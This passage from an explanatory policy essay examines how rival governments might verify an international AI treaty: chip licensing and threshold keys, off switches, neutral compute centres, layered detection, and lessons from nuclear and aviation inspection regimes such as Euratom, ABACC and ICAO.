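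It would hardly matter who employed the person who installed such a device. But the device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration version. They also assume that somebody monitors the building to make sure all traffic passes through it. The device could reveal the results of a forbidden run leaving the site, but it wouldn't directly prevent the run, and it couldn't help with undeclared sites.

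Countries without their own specialists would still have to trust someone else's judgement that the device was safe. Harack and colleagues favour developing the equipment in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. These countries could then at least listen to experts who worked for neither the US nor the Chinese government.

### Who can switch the chips off

Some proposals go beyond record-keeping and would let the Verifier stop the Prover from using its own models or chips. In one, the Prover's data centre would encrypt a finished model with a key from each side. The Prover couldn't use the model until the neutral centre had tested it and the Verifier had released its key. This would prevent the Prover from using a forbidden model before the test. But the Verifier could delay and keep a rival's most expensive model locked for months.

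Chip licensing goes further by letting a chip work at full capacity only while it has a valid licence, which must be renewed when it expires. Some Intel processors already use a commercial version. In an AI treaty, much would depend on who issued the licences, and Harack and colleagues compare three options.

| Who issues the licences | What the Verifier gains | What happens if the Prover leaves the treaty |
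|---|---|---|
| The Prover, while the Verifier watches | It sees every licence | The Prover's chips keep working |
| The Verifier | It can refuse a licence | The Prover's chips stop when their licences expire |
| Several parties jointly | It has a share in each decision | The chips stop if enough of the others refuse |

If the Prover issues its own licences, nobody else can stop its chips, but the Verifier can do little about a breach except complain or leave the treaty too. If the Verifier issues them, the Prover has more to lose by leaving, which should make the treaty more stable. But Harack and colleagues concede that the Verifier might then have "some arbitrary political control" over the Prover's use of its own hardware. The standard of non-domination is meant to rule out this kind of power, even if nobody uses it.

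They suggest that two states might accept the danger if each licensed the other's chips, much as nuclear powers live with the threat of retaliation. That is possible, but the two states would risk different amounts. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, and each state's losses in a shutdown would depend on what its economy and armed forces used the chips for.

Refusing to renew a licence can stop a run partway only if the licence expires before the run ends. A million chips could finish a run at the cap in about 70 hours, so licences would have to last less than three days. The operator would then need a new licence more than twice a week, and so would every hospital or bank that relied on the same chips.

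### Five keys

Joint licensing looks like a compromise because no single government has to be in charge. Suppose China is the Prover, and China, the United States, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland each hold a key. A licence needs signatures from at least *k* of the five, so any *k* holders can issue one, and any 6 − *k* can block one by refusing to sign, since only *k* − 1 holders would remain.

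| Signatures required (*k*) | Signatures China needs from others | Refusals that block a licence | Who can stop China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Any one of the other four |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Any two of the other four |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Any three of the other four |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | All of the other four together |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Nobody without China's consent |

If all five keyholders had to sign each licence (*k* = 5), the United States could stop China's chips by refusing to sign. Accidentally destroying one key would have the same effect, because nobody could issue another licence. If three signatures were required (*k* = 3), the United States would have to persuade two of the three neutral countries to refuse as well, which would protect China better. But China would need only two friendly countries to sign with it to license a run that the United States considered a violation. If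 one signature were enough (*k* = 1), China could license itself, and the scheme wouldn't bind it at all.

The same problem arises with any number of key holders, however their votes are weighted. If the Prover's own signature is enough for a licence, the scheme doesn't bind the Prover. If that signature isn't enough, the other key holders can stop the Prover's chips by all refusing to sign. The scheme's designers can use cryptography to choose which group of countries has that power, but they can't remove it without freeing the Prover from the limit.

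With an off switch, by contrast, the chips run until enough key holders agree to stop them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give its council an off switch. If the Prover can veto a shutdown, the switch doesn't bind it, but without a veto, the other key holders can together shut down its chips. When the key holders can't agree, the chips keep running under an off switch, whereas under licensing they stop when the last licence expires. A government would therefore prefer licences if it feared a secret superintelligence project more than it feared its rivals, and the switch otherwise.

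A narrower licence would make misuse less harmful. If, for example, chips needed a licence only to join a group large enough for a big training run, refusing it would stop the training but leave hospitals and banks with the services they used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This is sensible, but several governments could still misuse the power together. For a first agreement between rivals, equipment that records what chips do but can't stop them seems the better choice, even though governments would have to respond to violations by other means.

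### What people would still have to decide

Someone still has to write the tests that a verification program runs. The program can establish that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations, or that a model scored below 50 on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, but neither result shows that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that choosing technical rules that achieve a policy's aims is a separate problem. Even if an international agency wrote the tests, a government could accuse it of favouring one country's models.

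Someone also has to interpret unclear results. If the limit is 50 and a model scores 48 with a margin of error of 5, the machine can report a pass, but the other government may not be reassured. In such cases, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors look at part of the evidence and release only a yes or a no for each judgment. Microsoft and Huawei set some precedent for this by letting governments examine their source code under tight control.

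An assessor's memory can't be erased like a computer's. Harack and colleagues discuss banning assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live for years in a place cut off from outside communication, which the researchers think would usually be unworkable. Both governments would also ask who had appointed the assessor, a question the technology was supposed to make less important.

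The governments would also have to agree on a host for the neutral centre. The host could seize the centre, and a small host might find it hard to resist pressure from a large country. Harack and colleagues think hosting would give a country little power, especially if there were several centres in different countries. Each side might also keep the right to erase or destroy the centre's machines if someone attacked the centre. That would protect each side's secrets, but the treaty would have to specify what followed if one side did so during a test.

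Finally, governments would still have to decide how to respond to a failed test. They could demand an explanation, impose sanctions, leave the treaty or do nothing. Better evidence would make it harder for them to pretend nothing had happened, but the IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that they can disagree for years about what to do even when nobody disputes the physical evidence.

### The sceptics' case

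The neutral centre would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Harack and colleagues cite 2024 research by Sella Nevo and others at RAND, which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Harack and colleagues know of no robust public solution to this problem and expect mutual inspection to make it harder. They think construction could start at once but accept that the centre may prove infeasible, which would undermine several of their proposals. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing such a centre needs "a tall order".

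Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance of a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round technical verification methods until researchers have made substantial progress and tested the methods under attack.

The work may also take too long. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years before enough chips had them. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari adds that the scheme depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the development would take. Equipment outside the chips should be quicker to develop.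 Harack and colleagues think some of it might need only several months of focused effort, though they are less sure how long it would take to install on a large scale.

One good reply from supporters is that the equipment doesn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as IAEA seals do. This is a reasonable standard for chips in storage, but it offers less protection during a training run that may end before the inspectors arrive.

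The other reply is that no single method has to work perfectly. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices on the network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and they were independent, all six together would have a chance of

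1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88 per cent.

The layers wouldn't be fully independent, however. An undeclared site would escape the chip, cable and power checks at declared sites, so only the three layers that depend on people could detect it. With the same figures, they would do so about 66 per cent of the time.

Who employs the inspector matters a great deal for the methods that depend on people. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who knew about a forbidden run would be taking a serious risk by telling anyone. He might still tell an international inspector, but he would never tell an American official, because his own government would probably treat that as spying.

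## Arrangements that mix national and international verification

The experts who inspect Brazilian nuclear plants are usually Argentine. Their own government pays their salaries, but during a visit they work for an agency that the two countries run together, and an IAEA inspector normally accompanies them. An engineer who wanted to report a secret programme could therefore approach either the Argentine inspector or the IAEA one.

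It matters who employs the inspector, who judges the evidence and who acts on that judgment, and these may be different people. Five existing arrangements divide the work differently. Two check nuclear material: Euratom, the European inspectorate backed by a court, and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks for signs of nuclear explosions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air travel.

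| Arrangement | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | European Commission inspectors, whose findings IAEA inspectors check | The Commission, and the IAEA separately | The Commission, under the European court; the IAEA's Board can go to the UN Security Council |
| ABACC | Argentine inspectors in Brazil and Brazilian inspectors in Argentina, alongside the IAEA | A joint secretariat and commission, and the IAEA separately | The two governments; the IAEA's Board can go to the Security Council |
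| CTBTO | An international network of stations | Each member state for itself | Member states, alone or together |
| FATF | Experts from other countries, with FATF staff | The member governments together | Governments and banks |
| ICAO audits | ICAO's auditors | ICAO, then each country's aviation authority | Each country's aviation authority |

### Two inspectorates in one plant

Euratom's inspectors had been at work for years when diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The Soviet Union dismissed their work as self-inspection because West European allies were vouching for West Germany. It wanted the IAEA to carry out the inspections instead. Euratom's members didn't want to give up an inspectorate they already had.

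*The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (IAEA, 1973) added a second layer of verification for the seven Euratom members that had no nuclear weapons. Euratom would continue inspecting, and the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. The IAEA also had to take account of how effective the European system was, so good work by Euratom should have left the IAEA with less to do.

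Euratom can object to individual IAEA inspectors, though the IAEA's Board may step in if repeated refusals obstruct the work. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, Euratom can ask the inspectors to study it on Euratom's premises instead of taking a copy to Vienna. An international AI agency could similarly read a laboratory's training code in the national regulator's office. These rules give Euratom's members some protection against the IAEA, but a member with something to hide could also rely on a sympathetic Euratom to shield it from scrutiny.

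The nuclear-armed members wanted different terms. France accepted IAEA checks only on material it chose to submit, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977). The United States and China would probably ask for the same terms for their AI programmes.

### Argentine inspectors in Brazil

In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, Marco Marzo told an Israeli audience how ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, had begun. Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the agency, said that when he and his Argentine colleagues started drafting common rules in July 1990, they expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, and nobody had mentioned a joint agency. The two governments exchanged lists of nuclear plants and material in January 1991 and were inspecting each other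 before they signed a treaty that July.

The treaty put these inspections under a joint body, ABACC, but left the inspectors on their governments' payrolls. In Marzo's time each government supplied about 35 experts. ABACC's commission approved the list, and its secretariat chose a team for each visit. Each country has two of the four commissioners, so neither can outvote the other. An Argentine laboratory analyses samples collected in Brazil, and vice versa.

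ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina. It says this keeps the results impartial, though the inspectors have a strong interest in what the other country is doing. Marzo said that inspectors felt they were representing their own country, which would suffer if the other side diverted material for a bomb. This stake makes them vigilant, and the arrangement is fair because both countries have the same stake.

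ABACC also covers military nuclear work, which the Euratom treaty exempts. One Brazilian enrichment plant stood on a navy base. Marzo's Argentine counterpart planned the surprise inspections there and told him the date of each only after it was over. The operator could delay the inspectors for two hours at most. American officials worried about a Chinese navy data centre would want similar inspections, but they would be asking for more than Argentina did, because Brazil had already renounced the weapons the inspectors were looking for.

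Once, a plant operator refused to give the inspectors some information. ABACC's secretary faxed the four commissioners, one of them told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to cooperate, and ABACC had the information about a week later. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose Board might not meet for three months. But ABACC got the information quickly because the president wanted the arrangement to work, and Marzo admitted he didn't know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad.

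ABACC, the nuclear inspectorate run jointly by Argentina and Brazil, has continued its inspections. It had carried out more than 3,200 by 2021, according to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021). It still carried out 114 in 2020, when the pandemic halted American and Russian inspections under New START.

The IAEA has checked ABACC's findings since 1994 on much the same terms as Euratom's. The two agencies must reach independent conclusions without duplicating each other's work, and Marzo thought these aims conflicted. In the early years, five or six inspectors might crowd into a small laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's inspectors insisted on bringing their own instruments from Vienna, and borrowed ABACC's when these broke. By 2021 the agencies had agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment. In a data centre, a second team would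 also expose secrets to more people, so it would be sensible to agree on shared equipment before the first visit.

### Shared data and separate verdicts

CTBTO members judge the shared recordings for themselves, but sharing them can restrain an accuser, because others can check the claim. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, because stations had picked up a tremor nearby. Seismologists outside the government used recordings from several countries to show that the tremor had come from under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

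Shared recordings help less when the signal is faint. In 2020 the US State Department said that activity at China's Lop Nur test site raised concerns about very small nuclear tests. China denied carrying out any. A very small explosion may leave no clear trace at distant stations, so the network couldn't settle the dispute, and no judge had the task of settling it. Disputes over forbidden training runs would probably resemble the one over Lop Nur more often than the one over Novaya Zemlya.

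### Checking the regulator

FATF evaluators examine a country's laws against money laundering, then check whether its authorities apply them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the evaluators assess 11 outcomes. Countries with weak controls can end up on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks then tend to look more closely at their payments.

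FATF's member governments decide which countries go on its lists, and some members are rivals of the countries they judge. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In July 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept it there. Pakistan said this proved its complaint that politics had influenced the decision. Pakistan's controls may well have justified the listing, but India, as a FATF member, had helped to judge a rival that was not a member.

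ICAO's auditors examine whether a country's aviation authority can supervise its airlines properly, rather than inspecting the airlines themselves, and they publish the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, so enforcement depends on national authorities that control access to their own airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments using ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's authority fell short, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. A country that sends most of its flights to the United States can't easily ignore the FAA's decisions.

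### Certifying states instead of laboratories

Trager and colleagues want to apply the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would draw up minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would write them into law and license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models that took more than, say, 10^24 operations to train. The organisation would certify states that had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

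Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. A stricter version would require every state to write these trade bans into its own laws before it could be certified. Governments would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender, so offenders often go unpunished. With the bans already in law, the punishment would happen unless governments acted together to stop it.

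Trager and colleagues admit that if a few large markets left, other countries could follow one after another. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI-dependent goods a year, and complying with the standards costs it $3 billion. If all its customers are members, losing its certificate would cost it $10 billion, so it complies. If the United States and China buy 70 per cent of these exports and both leave, losing the certificate would cost only $3 billion, and the country no longer has a financial reason to stay. Its departure would then give the next country less reason to stay.

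Customs officers would also struggle, because a shipment of toys looks the same whether or not a certified model designed them, and software doesn't pass through a port. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would have to develop better controls on software.

The plan's main attraction is secrecy. American regulators would deal with American laboratories and Chinese regulators with Chinese ones, so international staff would see few technical details. But the staff might need some of those details to write the standards. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold for a licence should fall, and the laboratory's government might not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a state's recommendation without the explanation, but other countries would then have to accept a rule for reasons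 known only to their rival.

The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so it would miss much of what rivals most want to verify. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected military agreements to take longer, and they hoped civilian rules would give governments some practice.

No government appears to have adopted the proposal, but other writers have taken up parts of it. Belfield treats certifying states and inspecting individual projects as two ends of a spectrum, and his proposed limits on chip sales resemble the proposal's export bans. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the search for a single AI institution had already faded and that several overlapping ones were more likely.

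A US rule of January 2025 resembled the export half of the plan. It sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips, but the US government alone chose the groups. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before most of it was due to apply. A country with restricted access had no international standard it could meet to gain more, and nobody outside the US government to appeal to. This is a fair argument for the certificate that Trager and colleagues proposed.

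### Alarms that no government has to raise

Andersson Sundén and colleagues start from the evidence instead of the regulator. They propose a new organisation with three layers:

- A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud computing, along with any data that operators volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked.
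- Unexplained computation would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, as described earlier.

These mixed arrangements borrow the idea of a monitoring network from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), but an AI network would depend more on the state being checked. Russia can't stop an explosion on its territory from shaking the ground in Norway, where seismometers can record it. Most of the data in an AI network would come from the state under suspicion or from companies that have to obey it. Chip exports are an exception, because the seller's country has its own records.

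National electricity figures would be of little use for finding hidden chips. The 100,000 hidden chips in an earlier example would draw 140 megawatts, less than 0.02 per cent of China's average electricity use of more than 1,000 gigawatts. The network would need readings from individual power lines, and even those would miss a secret site that ran on its own gas turbines. Satellites might spot the turbines, so the proposal's support for national technical means is important.

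The automatic trigger deals well with governments' reluctance to accuse one another, but it can't make a host admit inspectors. The proposal also doesn't settle who would decide that a violation had occurred. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an institution like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where a council of governments decides this. If the AI body had a similar council, its members could divide along their usual political lines even when no government had made the accusation.

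### National institutes as the intermediary

In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their national AI institutes in a network that didn't include China. Belfield's agency would grow out of these institutes. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for a particular danger, and their governments then require that test, it becomes in effect an international standard. Companies would have a reason to support the institutes, because one common test is cheaper than a dozen slightly different ones.

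The institutes could also verify compliance with a treaty. Their staff already know the companies, can obtain security clearances that no foreigner would get, and can return the next day if they find a discrepancy. A rival government would receive only their findings and enough evidence to test them. But most of the institutes' work so far has been testing models with the companies' consent, and they would have to learn to count chips and reconstruct training runs.

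A bigger difficulty is that each institute belongs to the government whose programme it would report on. Hans Blix, quoted by Trager and colleagues, compared IAEA inspections to lift inspections. He said that a sign certifying a lift would be less credible if the owner of the house had done the inspection. The head of a national institute could lose his job for an unwelcome report. His government might also not tell him about a secret military run, and he could then sign a false report in good faith.

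Even an honest regulator can get too close to the companies it supervises. Aviation authorities around the world accepted the Boeing 737 MAX largely because the FAA had approved it, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

An outside body could re-inspect some of the sites the institute had approved. Suppose it chooses 10 of a country's 50 data centres at random. If the institute has filed false reports on 10 of the 50, the chance of catching at least one false report is about 92 per cent. If it has filed only one, the chance is 20 per cent. Aviation auditors mostly look for weak regulators, which make mistakes in many places. A government hiding a single forbidden run would make sure that its other 49 reports were perfect. This is the main reason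 to doubt that aviation-style audits could verify a rival's programme, although they could work well for safety rules that most governments want to follow.

One remedy, modelled on ABACC, would be for Chinese institute staff to join Americans in checking an American data centre, and for Americans to do the same in China, under a joint secretariat. Each side would lose some of the secrecy that made national institutes attractive. For smaller countries, Trager and colleagues propose a gentler arrangement, in which the international organisation inspects companies at their government's request. This might suit Kenya, because it wouldn't have to train a full inspectorate of its own, and other countries would find the results easier to believe.

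### One accusation or two

Combining national and international verification works best for collecting evidence. Argentina and Brazil can't agree to overlook each other's secrets without also deceiving the IAEA, and the IAEA can compare its findings with those of two teams of local experts. Each country has the same power over the other. Of the five arrangements, ABACC together with the IAEA probably comes closest to meeting the standards of both non-domination and impartiality.

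When two teams collect evidence, someone has to decide what happens if they disagree. Suppose a national team and an international team each detect 60 per cent of violations and accuse 5 per cent of innocent states, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Violations detected | Innocent states accused |
|---|---|---|
| One team's accusation is enough | 84% | About 10% |
| Both teams must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

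A government that feared cheating would want the first rule, while one that feared false accusations would want the second. They would disagree about thresholds, just as two governments do when they inspect each other, but here the disagreement would be about how to count the teams' votes.

Enforcement is harder still. If Brazil broke its promises, the case could go to the Security Council, where Brazil, unlike the United States and China, has no veto. Trager and colleagues avoid the Security Council by relying on trade, but trade sanctions work best for the countries with the largest markets, which are also the United States and China. A mixed arrangement could give these two countries better evidence about each other and give everyone else a reason to trust that evidence, but it would not settle who could make either of them comply.

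### Whether trust came first

Both regional systems developed between countries that had stopped preparing to fight each other. France and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty only twelve years after the Second World War, but by then they had shared control of coal and steel for five years. West Germany had also promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and the United States protected both countries.

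Argentina and Brazil took about ten years to get from a nuclear agreement to regular inspections. Marzo recalled that they signed the agreement in 1980 but carried out only the parts on safety and radiation protection. According to the news agency IPS, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney decided in the mid-1980s to be more open with each other, after civilians had replaced the military governments. A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and an Argentine delegation saw Brazil's centrifuges soon afterwards. Regular inspections followed about three years later.

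These visits were already a mild form of verification, so checking began while trust was still developing. That trust was incomplete. Brazil's air force had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon suitable for a nuclear test, and President Fernando Collor closed it only in September 1990, two months before the two countries announced their common system.

The INF Treaty shows that inspections can begin with less trust than this, although Mikhail Gorbachev had already improved relations with Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors but never gave a joint body the power to settle disputes. Euratom's members accepted a court, and Argentina and Brazil accepted a joint agency overseen by the IAEA. Countries seem to need more trust to accept someone else's verdict than to admit a rival's inspectors, though with so few cases this is only a guess.

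Some attempts at mutual inspection have failed. IPS quotes ABACC's Argentine secretary, Antonio Oliveira, as saying that the model could help India and Pakistan, the Middle East or the two Koreas. The Koreas had already tried something like it in 1992, when they set up a joint commission to arrange nuclear inspections of each other. The South wanted the right to demand inspections at short notice, the North refused, and no inspection ever took place.

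India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack those sites, including the January after they fought at Kargil in 1999. Nobody inspects the sites, so either list could be incomplete. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres on the same terms even if they trusted each other little, and any later inspectors would need such lists.
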